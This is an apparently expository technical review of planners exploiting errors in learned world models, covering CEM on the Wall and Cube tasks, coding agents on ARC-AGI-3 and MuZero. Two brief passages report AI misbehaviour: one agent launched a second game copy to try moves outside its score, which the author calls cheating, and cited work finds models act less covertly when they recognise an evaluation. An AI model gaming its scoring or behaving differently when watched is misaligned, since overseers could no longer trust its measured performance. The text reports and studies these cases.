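The main planner in the experiments is CEM. In each of 30 iterations, it draws 300 sequences of 25 actions and keeps the best 30. It returns the mean of the last distribution as its plan, after 9,000 predictions.

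The main experiments use three simulated tasks. In Wall, an agent has to go through a door from one room to reach a goal in the other. TwoRoom is a similar task, and in Cube, a robot arm has to move a cube to a target. Wall uses DINO-WM, and the other two use LeWM. There are 148 Wall problems and 200 for each of the other tasks.

Tian and colleagues ran the search once on each problem, extracted the current plan after every iteration, and executed each of these plans in the simulator from the same start. They call a plan "adversarial" if it reaches the goal in the model but misses it in the simulator, by analogy with adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has optimised until a classifier mislabels them. This is the same phenomenon as model exploitation.

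They measure the adversarial rate, which is the share of problems that the final plan fails among those that the plan solved after at least one iteration.

### More search, worse plans

On Wall, the success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. Predicted cost kept falling while the plans got worse. The success rate fell only slightly on the other two tasks, from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom. On all three tasks, 30 iterations cut the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200.

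On 122 Wall problems, the plan worked at some iteration of the search, but on 64 of them the final plan failed, an adversarial rate of 52%. The rate was 16% on Cube and 7% on TwoRoom. Tian and colleagues could compare the working plan with the failing one on 61 Wall problems, and in every case the model gave the failing plan the lower, and therefore better, cost.

The rate probably overstates the problem somewhat, because each search has 30 chances to succeed. A plan that ends near the edge of the goal region may succeed after one iteration and fail after the next. The 122 problems are 82% of the total, although no single iteration solved more than 56%. Rates as low as TwoRoom's are therefore hard to interpret. On Wall, though, this kind of luck can't explain why the success rate peaks and then keeps falling.

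To find out what drives the decline, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a single iteration on Wall. At iteration 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates showed up as a difference in true cost. At iteration 20 the figure was 44%, and the rest was model error. This is probably because early candidates differ widely, so the model can distinguish a plan that heads for the door from one that heads for a corner, while later candidates are similar and have about the same true cost, so model errors largely determine which 30 the planner keeps.

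Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, found a milder version of this with a planner that improves its plans by following the model's gradients. The task was to steer a simulated ant-like robot through a maze. The distance to the target after execution was 25.3 with no optimisation, 23.0 after 10 optimisation steps, 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept shrinking, and the gap between the predicted and actual distances nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

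The model also had to choose the best of eight plans. When the eight came from recorded actions, it chose the plan that was actually best 27% of the time, about twice the 12.5% expected from chance. When they were the top-scoring plans from separate searches, it did so 12.0% of the time. A model can thus be reasonably good at choosing among ordinary plans but no better than chance at choosing among those its own search produces.

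Tian and colleagues repeated their test on 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Some used model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a planner that averages all its samples, giving more weight to those with low predicted cost. Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Both groups include all three world models and both planners. With CEM, DINO-WM lost 52% on Wall and nothing on PushT, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place. On Wall, JEPA-WM lost 14% with CEM and 32% with MPPI. A good result for one combination is therefore weak evidence about another, even when they share a model or a planner.

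If failing plans could be identified from the model's own output, running plans in a simulator would be unnecessary. Tian and colleagues tested several scores meant to flag failing plans on problems that an earlier iteration had solved, and measured each score by its AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

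| Warning score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from predicted end state to nearest training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The scores fail because the search has already pushed the predicted end state towards the goal, which is an ordinary scene. On Wall, the predicted end states of all but one of the adversarial plans were as close to the training data as real images are.

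The actions themselves were slightly more informative on Wall, where some were larger than any in the training data. Scoring plans by their share of such actions gave an AUROC of 0.63 on Wall, but neither of the two action scores exceeded 0.56 on Cube. Clipping every action to the range of the training data lowered Wall's adversarial rate from 52% to 37%. Cube's rate stayed at 16%, because the bad plans on Cube combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts.

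### Positions that moved half as far

Tian and colleagues then looked for the cause of the failures on Wall. The training data for this task is 1,920 random trajectories of 50 steps each. DINO-WM can take measurements such as position as input alongside the images, in which case it predicts both.

In the Wall images, the agent moves two units for every unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model learned both rates, so it underestimated by half how much an action changes the agent's position, and the planner chose actions that were too large. In one example, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

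The validation loss, which measures prediction error on held-out recordings, was normal, presumably because those recordings contain the same wrong positions, so a model that has learned the mistake matches them well. The simulator could expose the mistake because it didn't contain the same error.

Tian and colleagues then repaired the model by training it further on corrected positions. The planner's adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%, and its success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.82. When they read the correct positions from the images instead of the simulator, the adversarial rate was 3% and the success rate was 0.85. On a set of 50 problems, the same extra training reached a success rate of 0.84 with corrected labels but only 0.42 with the original ones, so the gain came from correcting the labels.

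The proposal worked as intended here, but it is not clear that the planner was needed to find this particular error. The error affected movement throughout the task, so random plans would probably have revealed it too, if somebody had compared predicted positions with the simulator's. The planner's contribution was to show that the error mattered. A learned model has many small discrepancies, and this one caused failures on half of the problems the planner had solved. People still had to work out that the labels were the cause, because the failing plans didn't show it.

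In TwoRoom, Tian and colleagues recomputed some stored averages that the LeWM network uses to normalise its internal signals, which cut the validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012. The planner's success rate went from 0.77 to 0.76 and its adversarial rate from 7% to 10%. Those changes may be noise, but the much lower loss didn't produce better plans.

### Reading the actions back

Retraining the world model requires knowing what is wrong with it. Tian and colleagues also propose a repair, the round-trip check, that changes the planner's score and leaves the model as it is. A small second network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates which actions would lead from the first to the second. If its estimate differs from the actions in the plan, the plan gets a penalty.

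The idea comes from *ACID* (2026), which compares each individual action with its estimate and reports gains on four world models. But the models Tian and colleagues tested predict one state for each block of five actions, and many blocks connect the same two states. In open space, moving right and then up leads to the same place as moving up and then right. Two states can therefore reveal a block's total movement but not its individual actions. On TwoRoom, a network that estimated the total explained 96% of the variance on held-out data, while one that estimated individual actions did no better than always guessing the average.

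Let $s(a_t)$ be the sum of the actions in block $t$, $g$ the small network, and $H$ the number of blocks. The mismatch of a plan is

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\lVert g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\rVert^2,$$

and the planner minimises

$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\,r(a).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the candidates in the current iteration. The ratio, which also comes from *ACID*, puts the two terms on the same scale. The weight $\beta$ is the only setting to tune, and Tian and colleagues chose its value using about 50 separate problems per task.

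For example, suppose the actions of a block add up to 10 units to the right, but the two predicted states look like the start and end of a 6-unit move. The block then contributes $(6-10)^2 = 16$ to the sum. A block whose predicted states match its actions contributes nothing. The check only has to penalise a bad plan more than a good one, by a margin larger than the model's error in the bad plan's favour.

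This table compares the final plan's success rate with and without the check for the 13 combinations. For MPPI, the adversarial rate is for the average plan, while the success rates come from executing a sampled plan.

| Planner | Task and model | Success without check | Success with check | Adversarial rate without check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | Wall, DINO-WM | 0.24 | 0.55 | 68% |
| CEM | Wall, DINO-WM | 0.39 | 0.76 | 52% |
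| CEM | Reacher, LeWM | 0.37 | 0.41 | 47% |
| MPPI | Wall, JEPA-WM | 0.56 | 0.94 | 32% |
| MPPI | Cube, LeWM | 0.62 | 0.72 | 17% |
| CEM | Cube, LeWM | 0.64 | 0.79 | 16% |
| CEM | Wall, JEPA-WM | 0.71 | 0.75 | 14% |
| CEM | PushT, LeWM | 0.82 | 0.81 | 8% |
| CEM | TwoRoom, LeWM | 0.77 | 0.81 | 7% |
| MPPI | TwoRoom, LeWM | 0.86 | 0.80 | 7% |
| CEM | PushT, JEPA-WM | 0.67 | 0.52 | 6% |
| CEM | PushT, DINO-WM | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0% |
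| CEM | PointMaze, DINO-WM | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0% |

The check helped all seven planners with high adversarial rates, five of them by a statistically significant margin. The gain was small on Reacher, a two-jointed arm, where the effects of the actions in a block don't simply add up. The check brought no significant gain for the six planners with low rates, and success fell by 15 points on PushT with JEPA-WM. Tian and colleagues advise using the adversarial rate to decide which planners to repair, and leaving those with low rates alone.

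On Wall with CEM, the check did better than the alternatives tested. Stopping the search at its best iteration gave 0.56, comparing individual actions gave 0.64, and penalising plans on which five predictors disagreed gave 0.61. The predictors probably shared much of the error because they had all learned from the same mislabelled data.

The check cannot catch every error. For example, if a model wrongly predicts that an agent glides through a wall at normal speed, each predicted step matches its action and the penalty stays low. The wrong prediction also stays in the model, where a different search may find it.

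### What a pass covers

The adversarial rate counts only plans that the model overrates. It excludes problems that no iteration solved, which were 26 of 148 on Wall and 48 of 200 on Cube. In some of those, the model may have underrated a plan that would have worked. If a model of Wall left out the door, the planner would probably never get through it. There would then be no solved problems to lose, so the test would not detect the error, just as in Jiang's grid with the missing gate.

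The choice of starts and goals also limits the test. In the LeWM evaluation, Maes and colleagues take both from the same recorded trajectory, with the goal 25 steps after the start on Cube. This ensures that the goal is reachable, but it also makes the test problems resemble the training data. A user who sets goals freely may send the planner into situations unlike those in the training data. Zhou and colleagues tested DINO-WM on a version of Wall with walls and doors in positions that the training data hadn't included, and its success rate was 0.82, against 0.96 on the standard version.

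The test depends on a simulator that can return to exactly the same start. Wall alone took 148 × 30 = 4,440 executions, which would take 74 hours on a physical robot that needs a minute per attempt. About 50 problems may be enough to sort planners into high and low rates, since a separate set of 50 gave the same two groups for ten of the combinations. That would still take 25 hours on the robot.

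The search budget is easier to overlook. With the model, problems and planner unchanged, CEM's plan solved about 80 of the Wall problems (0.54) after 10 iterations, 58 after 30 and about 41 after 60. At least 22 of the problems solved at 10 iterations were therefore no longer solved at 30, and at least 16 of those solved at 30 were no longer solved at 60. With the round-trip check, the success rate on Wall still fell from 0.76 after 30 iterations to 0.65 after 60.

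A longer search doesn't always reduce success. On Cube, CEM scored 0.64 with either 30 or 60 iterations. But a developer who tested only the final plan at one budget could not have known that success would hold steady on Cube but not on Wall. Executing the plan after every iteration is more informative, because a single run covers every smaller number of iterations and shows whether success is already falling. It makes sense to run this test at the longest search anyone might later use. The number of candidates per iteration is a separate setting. Tripling it changed success from 0.39 to 0.45 on Wall and from 0.64 to 0.59 on Cube, neither a significant gain.

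Search budgets change in practice. Maes and colleagues list up to 30 iterations for PushT and 10 for their other tasks, and report that LeWM plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. A developer could easily use the time saved to search for longer.

Replanning makes these failures harder to see. Most robot planners execute all or part of a plan, take a new image and plan again, and benchmarks usually report success for the whole episode. Zhou and colleagues report a success rate of 0.96 on Wall with replanning and 0.74 for a single plan. Tian and colleagues measured 0.88 after a second plan. The released procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse, and the second plan solved about three-quarters of the problems that the first had failed. With the check, success after two plans was 0.89, almost the same.

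For a developer who will deploy exactly that procedure, 0.88 is the relevant number, because the 52% adversarial rate comes from a longer search that the procedure never runs. Still, 46% of the first plans failed. On Wall, a failed first plan only makes the agent take a detour. On Cube, a second plan raised success only from 0.64 to 0.70, and one of the failed plans dropped the cube far from its target, so a robot holding something breakable would need its first plan to be right.

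## A coding agent that checks its own model of a game by acting on it

A planner like CEM scores every plan with a formula a developer fixed beforehand, but a general AI agent can do the same job with much less fixed in advance. Sergey Rodionov's *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* describes an agent that writes its world model as a Python program, writes a planner to search that program, and decides when to rely on either. It plays ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Each game has several levels and comes without instructions, so players have to work out from their moves what the actions do and how to win.

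The agent can simulate as many moves as it likes, but every move in the real game counts against its score. The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the agent's move count on each level it completes with the median for people who completed that level. The Decoder, a technology news site, explained when the benchmark came out that beating the human median earns no bonus and that later levels carry more weight. An agent that matches the median on the first four levels of a six-level game and never finishes the last two scores about 48%.

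### Three checks

Rodionov's agent runs on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 as the language model. A control script starts each game, passes on the observations and sends the same prompts whatever the game. The agent fills in templates for three jobs: computing the next state after an action, drawing a state as a frame (a 64-by-64 grid of characters, the form in which the game presents itself), and planning. Its workspace also contains three checking programs:

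1. The world-model verifier feeds the actions from earlier attempts through the agent's program and compares the predicted frames with the ones the game really produced.
2. The planner verifier takes each level that the agent has already solved, gets a plan from the planner and runs it in the world model, where it must complete the level.
3. The plan executor carries out a new plan in the real game, one action at a time. After each action it compares the predicted frame with the observed one. At the first mismatch it stops and saves the evidence.

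Only the executor tests the planner's proposed actions in the real game. The replay check also compares predictions with the real game, but on actions that the agent chose earlier, often with an older version of the program. The planner check doesn't use the real game. If the model no longer includes a wall, the planner may find a shortcut through it on an old level, and the plan will pass because it is checked against the same model. The rules don't let the agent return to a completed level, so it can't try the shortcut in the real game.

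### A grey tile

In this invented game, the replay check passes and the execution check fails. The player stands on a row of eight cells, with the goal in cell 8 and a grey tile in cell 6. A second, empty row runs below. The agent has pressed "right" three times and moved from cell 1 to cell 4. It writes a program whose only rule is that each press moves the player one cell. But the grey tile sends the player back to cell 1.

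The replay check compares three recorded moves with the program's predictions, and all three match. The planner then searches for the shortest path to the goal and picks the four-move route straight ahead over the six-move detour through the lower row. The executor plays the first move, and the player lands in cell 5, as predicted. For the second move, the model predicts cell 6, but the real frame shows the player in cell 1. The executor stops with two moves unplayed. The failed move is now part of the recordings, so the replay check fails until the agent adds a rule for grey tiles.

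If the grey tile is instead ordinary floor and the program treats it as a wall, the planner takes the detour, every predicted frame matches the real one, and the agent reaches the goal two moves later than it could have. All three checks pass and the error stays in the program, as with Jiang's missing gate.

The replay check is weak for another reason. The agent keeps editing the program until the check passes, so the recordings act as training data. A program that stored every recorded frame would pass without being able to predict any new ones. To prevent this, the prompts in a July follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (Rodionov, 2026), forbid the agent to load real observations into the program. They let it patch individual frames that it can't explain, but the verifier then prints a warning, and the prompts describe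 each patch as a sign that a real rule is still missing.

### Twenty-five games

The first paper tested the agent on the benchmark's 25 public games. It played each game once, from an empty workspace, with a cap of 1,500 moves per level. With GPT-5.5 it solved 15 games completely and averaged 58.12%. With GPT-5.4 it solved 8 and averaged 41.29%.

Results varied widely from game to game. GPT-5.5 used 1,586 moves on the first level of one game without finishing it, while GPT-5.4 completed four of that game's six levels. On another game, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 57.80%. Of the ten games that GPT-5.5 failed to solve, seven ended early because of service outages or usage limits, so the 58.12% score probably understates what the system could do. But the score may also be inflated, because the games were public and Rodionov did most of the development on one of them.

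His main explanation for the failures is premature commitment. Once it has a working program, the agent may keep refining that program and planning with it without considering that the basic idea may be wrong. This is a problem for the whole approach, because a planner can only propose plans that make sense in its model. If the agent thinks the goal is to collect keys, its plans will test many details about keys but not whether keys matter.

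Another limitation is that the agent can avoid the execution check. The prompt instructs it to use the executor as early as possible and to treat any mismatch as an error it must fix before continuing. But the agent can also play moves directly in the game, without the executor. The paper doesn't report how many moves went through the executor or how many errors it caught, so it is unclear how much the check contributed.

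Rodionov's follow-up gives some indirect evidence. It compared four versions of a simplified agent, all of which could write and run code. The first only had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program, the third received regular prompts to simplify that program, and the fourth also had the replay and planner checks. The executor was still in the fourth version's workspace, but no prompt mentioned it. The scores are average RHAE over the same 25 games, in percent. The "xhigh" setting lets the model reason for longer than "high".

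| Model and effort | Text | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The version with checks scored highest in every row, sometimes by less than a point, and used 1.8 to 3.3 times the computing resources of the text version. It also had ready-made templates that the others lacked, so the checks may not explain all of its lead. In most comparisons, the choice of language model affected scores more than the design did.

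With GPT-5.5 on high effort, the fourth version scored 65.6% without being told to use the executor, while the original agent, which was told to use it, scored 58.12%. With GPT-5.4 the order was reversed, 39.2% against 41.29%. This isn't a clean comparison, because the two systems differ in other ways and the follow-up reran interrupted batches of games while the first paper kept them. Still, the results give no sign that telling the agent to use the executor makes a large difference. This is probably because an agent that plays its moves directly still gets a recording of every result, so the next replay check will expose a wrong prediction. The executor mainly keeps the agent from wasting moves after a prediction fails.

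### A benchmark that filled up in six months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1%. By July, Rodionov's fourth version, with some updates and running on GPT-5.6 Sol, completed every level of the public games and scored about 99%. The text version also completed every level at the highest effort setting, and scored 95.97%. Both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were released after the games became public, so Rodionov warns that the games may have been in their training data.

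The latest official results, dated 3 September 2026, are on ARC Prize's semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% on a setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same kind of change tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The 58% score from May therefore describes one early system, whose failures may not carry over to current models.

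Astra's habit of checking its predictions seems to carry over to a separate setup where it could run code. There, ARC Prize watched it write software for a maze game with guards and patrols, including a script that compared its predictions with its observations. ARC Prize points out that these games have deterministic rules and fixed goals, which makes the comparison easy. In a noisy environment, a single mismatch would not prove that the model is wrong.

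### An objective in words

A developer has to write a new score to make CEM look for errors, but can change a coding agent's objective with one sentence. The developer can tell the same agent, with the same program and knowledge of the game, either to finish the level or to find a move that its program predicts wrongly.

In the grey tile game, the two instructions could lead to different moves. An agent looking for errors would probably step on the grey tile at once, because it has never touched one. It would then find the error whether the program was too optimistic or too pessimistic about the tile. It might also use moves to test an odd-looking tile in a corner that no sensible route passes. The prompts in Rodionov's follow-up discourage this kind of exploration by asking the agent to complete all levels "using as few moves as possible, including exploration moves".

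Neither of Rodionov's papers compares the two instructions. The first paper suggests prompting the agent to choose actions that could falsify its model, but only as a future improvement. The closest he came to testing this was in a later version, where he prompted agents that kept failing a level to say what they may have overlooked and what they would try differently. The average score with GPT-5.5 rose from 74.8% to 82.0%, but he had also made the game software faster, and the prompt still told agents to solve the level.

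Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, come closer, with a different agent for the same games. Their agent mostly does what Rodionov's does: it plans towards the goal, and when a prediction fails it uses the failure to repair the program. They call this goal-directed falsification. They argue that it can't reveal a rule that the program has no way of representing, since no plan will ever depend on such a rule. So their agent also keeps a count of what happened each time it applied an action to a type of object in a given context, and it uses the counts to choose experiments. If it has seen a case $n$ times and the most common outcome occurred $m$ times, the case gets the priority

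$$1 - \frac{m}{1+n}.$$

A case seen once scores 0.5. After four tries, the score is 0.2 if every outcome was the same and 0.6 if the outcomes split evenly between two. An even split suggests that the program is treating two different situations as one.

Running on Claude Opus 4.8, the full system scored 78.40% on the public games. Removing this layer lowered the score by 20.24 points, which suggests that plans aimed at the goal leave important errors undiscovered. But the counts also help the agent rewrite its program, so better exploration may not account for all of the gain. The priority also measures doubt rather than error, so a rule that has held four times gets a low priority even if the fifth try would break it.

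The games are deterministic, so a direct comparison would be easy to set up. Developers could replay the same moves in two copies of a game to reach the same position, then give each copy to an agent with the same program. One agent would try to finish the level, and the other would look for wrong predictions. After both had made the same number of moves, the developers could count the errors each found and see which repaired program led to better play. In one run of an early version of Rodionov's setup, the agent seems to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try out moves without affecting its score. He closed this loophole and threw out the results because a player who does this is cheating. But a second copy would be ideal for a developer who wants to check a world model's predictions.

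### The same agent, a different search

Developers can rerun CEM in a test with the deployed code and settings. Using the same agent in both places gives much less assurance that the searches will match, because the agent decides how long to think, which explanations to consider and when to stop looking. Even identical setups can produce very different searches. In Rodionov's follow-up, the version with checks scored 4.76% on one game with GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort and left five levels unsolved, though it scored between 48% and 100% on that game in the three weaker settings. In a run he discarded for technical reasons, the agent used 1,008 moves on the first level of a game, where the human baseline is 61. He ran each setup only once per game, so his results can't show how often this happens, and a developer who relies on an agent's search would need to repeat the test many times.

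The agent may also behave differently in a test than in use because it recognises the test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models often recognised evaluations and took fewer covert actions when they did.

Rodionov hides the benchmark's name and each game's identity from the agent, mainly to stop it from looking up solutions. Developers could disguise a test of a world model in a similar way, as long as they give the agent its ordinary instruction to complete the task. An instruction to look for errors reveals the test. If the agent then finds more errors than in normal play, the developers can't tell whether the new objective led it to different places or it searched harder.

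## MuZero: how a planner's proposals keep it away from its model's errors

A coding agent chooses for itself which moves to consider, so it is hard to predict which errors in its program it will run into. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, is easier to analyse because a formula decides which moves its search examines. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) reports that MuZero matched DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set new records for average score on 57 Atari video games. Unlike AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules of each game, MuZero had to learn a model of them.

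### Fifty simulations

MuZero's model is a neural network with three parts. The representation part turns the current board or screen into a hidden state. The dynamics part takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The prediction part takes any hidden state and predicts its value (the reward still to come) and a probability for each action. These probabilities, called the policy prior, are MuZero's proposal distribution. The hidden states don't have to resemble real positions, because the model is trained only to predict rewards, values and action probabilities over sequences of five moves.

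MuZero chooses a move by Monte Carlo tree search. The tree starts from the current state, and each branch is an action. A simulation follows branches down the tree until it reaches a state that the tree doesn't contain yet. The model predicts that state and its value, and the search averages the result into every branch on the path. When the search ends, MuZero picks a move according to how often the search visited each branch from the current state.

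MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Atari has 18 actions, so there are 324 sequences of two actions and 5,832 of three. Each simulation adds at most one state to the search tree, so 50 simulations leave most of these sequences unexamined.

At each state, the search follows the action $a$ with the highest score

$$q_a + w\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}, \qquad w = 1.25+\log\frac{n+19{,}653}{19{,}652}.$$

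- $q_a$ is the average predicted return of the simulations that have gone through this branch, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It is 0 for a branch without visits.
- $p_a$ is the prior.
- $n_a$ is the number of visits to this branch, and $n$ is the total for all branches from the same state. The fraction grows as other branches get visits and shrinks as this one does.
- $w$ sets the weight of the prior. It is 1.25 after 50 simulations and 1.29 after 800.

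The value term adds nothing to the score of an unvisited branch, however high the model's value estimate for it would be, so its first visit must come from the prior.

Suppose a state has two actions, a safe move worth 0.6, which the model predicts correctly, and a trap worth 0.1, which the model predicts is worth 0.9. If the prior gives the trap 1%, then just before the 50th simulation the safe move has 49 visits and a score of about 0.77. The trap's score is only 0.01 × 7 × 1.25, or about 0.09, so the search never examines it.

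With a uniform prior of 50% on each move, the search first examines the trap on the fourth simulation (if the tie on the first simulation goes to the safe move). The trap then gets 40 of the 50 simulations, and MuZero will probably play it. This table shows how many simulations the search needs to reach the trap under other priors.

| Prior on the trap | Simulation that first examines it |
|---|---|
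| 50% | 4th |
| 10% | 40th |
| 1% | about 2,160th |
| 0.1% | about 55,600th |

MuZero can exclude illegal moves at the root of its search tree because the real game provides a list of legal ones. Further down it has no list, so a simulation could place a stone on an occupied point. Only the prior protects the search from such moves there, and Schrittwieser and colleagues rely on the network to learn quickly not to propose actions that never occur in its training games.

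### A model trained on its own games

MuZero's prior learns to match its search's visit counts, and its model learns from the games that search plays, so both concentrate on the same branches. Ross and Bagnell wanted half of the data to come from a separate exploration distribution. MuZero has no such distribution, but during training it adds random noise to the prior at the root, so the search occasionally visits unlikely actions.

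In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and Oliehoek measured how far the model's accuracy extends beyond those games. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 10 to play the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so every action sequence had one true result.

For a state and a sequence of $h$ actions, $v=\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}$ is the discounted sum of rewards in the real environment, and $\hat v$ is the same sum using the model's predicted rewards. The model's error on the sequence is $|v-\hat v|$.

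When the agents followed their usual policy, the model's errors were close to zero over a few steps but grew with the horizon. MuZero's training is supposed to produce a model that predicts the returns of policies correctly, but the learned model didn't fully do so even for the policy that had collected its data.

They then tried every possible action sequence from states the agents visited, using sequences of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments. The model's error tended to be larger on sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

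No sensible player would choose most of those sequences, so He and colleagues also tested each model on the same agent's policies from other stages of training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on the better policies that came later. This limits how much planning can improve play, because a search cannot identify a better policy if the model mispredicts its results.

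The pattern didn't appear for Breakout in this test. He et al. suggest that five steps may be too short for different policies to earn different rewards. When they extended the horizon to 50 steps, the mismatch was clearer across the three environments.

In another test, later Breakout models stayed accurate for earlier policies, while in the other two environments this accuracy declined during training. One explanation He and colleagues offer is that the Breakout agents never deleted old games from their training data; DAgger also keeps its old data.

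### Two models and two priors

To see how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues ran the tree search with the learned model and with the true one, each under the learned prior and under a uniform prior, which lets the search go anywhere. They replaced the network's value estimates with random play inside the model, so that differences in performance would come from the model and the prior.

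| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning horizon | 16 steps | 4 steps | 32 steps |
| Learned model, uniform prior | Some success, then a plateau | Failed | Some success after training |
| Learned model, learned prior | Better than the prior alone | Failed | No better than the prior alone |
| Did a uniform prior cost more with the learned model than with the true one? | Yes | Yes | No |

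In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, uniform search with the true model could still improve at around 64 simulations, while with the learned model it levelled off much earlier. In Lunar Lander, even search with the true model did no better than the prior alone once the agents were well trained, possibly because the horizon was only four steps. More training didn't help the learned model there, although its errors on the agent's usual play had shrunk.

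If the prior only made the search faster, a uniform search should catch up as simulations increase. With the learned model, the gap didn't seem to close quickly. He et al. suggest that the prior may also keep the search out of regions where the model is inaccurate.

That fits the finding about unlikely action sequences, but there is another possible explanation. The prior plays fairly well without any search. If the model's predictions were mostly noise, the visit counts would largely follow the prior, so removing the prior would hurt play even if the model were equally bad everywhere. Comparing the model's errors on the states each search examined would help separate the two explanations, but the experiment compares only scores.

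Breakout is the exception, since the prior made no more difference to planning with the learned model than to planning with the true one. This may be because the agents were still early in training, having seen only 100,000 steps of the game, against 200 million in the original work. When He and colleagues varied the horizon in Breakout, longer planning helped with the true model and hurt with the learned one. Planning with the learned model beat the prior alone only at very short horizons, such as 2 or 4 steps.

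### Longer searches in Go and Atari

Running more simulations weakens the prior's protection, since every branch with a non-zero prior eventually gets a visit. In the example, after about 4,300 simulations the trap with a 1% prior has more visits than the safe move, and MuZero would then prefer it.

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested trained agents with much larger search budgets than those used in training. In Go, they trained MuZero with searches of about 0.1 seconds, then let it search for up to 10 seconds. It kept pace with AlphaZero, which searched for the same time using the true rules. In Atari, where training used 50 simulations, scores improved slightly up to about 100 simulations and then stayed level or fell slightly. The researchers suggest that the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go.

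Even the Atari result is much milder than CEM's collapse on the Wall task when CEM searched for longer. The prior probably explains part of the difference, because it keeps sending most simulations to familiar moves.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) examined what the model predicts as it looks ahead. They trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (a game of getting five stones in a row), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, together with a decoder network that turns hidden states back into boards or screens. The decoded pictures grew blurrier the further ahead the model predicted. They were worse in Atari than in the board games, and worse for positions from early in training than for recent ones.

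In one Gomoku search tree, legal positions were clear but impossible ones were blurry, such as those with a stone placed on an occupied point or with play continuing after a win. The share of positions past the end of the game rose as the tree grew, because few legal moves are left to examine near the end of a game.

A predicted value can be accurate even when the picture is blurry. In Gomoku, the values remained accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. Guei and colleagues also found that in Go, the average of 15 or 30 predicted values along a line of play was much closer to the target than a single prediction, presumably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference, which they read as a sign that the errors there are consistently in one direction. The planners that Tian and colleagues tested on Wall don't benefit from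 averaging, because they score each plan only by its predicted end state.

Increasing the number of simulations led to stronger play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, which is easy to master. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance declined once the search reached thousands of simulations per move, more than a hundred times the 16 or 18 used in training. The board-game results come from games against ordinary opponents, which don't search for the program's weaknesses.

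### A robot that samples near its usual action

MuZero restricts its search as a by-product of making it efficient, whereas Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Back on Track*, restrict a robot planner's proposals deliberately. Their robot arm normally follows an existing policy, called the nominal policy. In simulation this is π0.5, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into actions. When a monitor detects signs that the policy is no longer making progress, CEM searches a learned world model for a short correction, and the nominal policy then resumes control.

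CEM needs varied candidates to find a correction, but implausible actions take the world model outside its training data and produce errors that the search can exploit. So Crosby and colleagues start the search from the action sequence the nominal policy proposes. The sequence has 60 dimensions (ten steps of six numbers each), but they vary it along only the 13 directions that account for 98% of the variation in recorded actions. They leave the gripper command as the policy set it.

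On ten kitchen tasks with altered starting positions, the full system raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5% over 3,000 paired trials. It succeeded in 369 trials where the nominal policy failed, and failed in 102 where the nominal policy succeeded. On a subset of four tasks, replacing the recorded directions with generic smooth noise lowered success from 80.9% to 76.2%. Both versions started from the nominal policy's action, so the 4.7-point drop measures only the value of the recorded directions.

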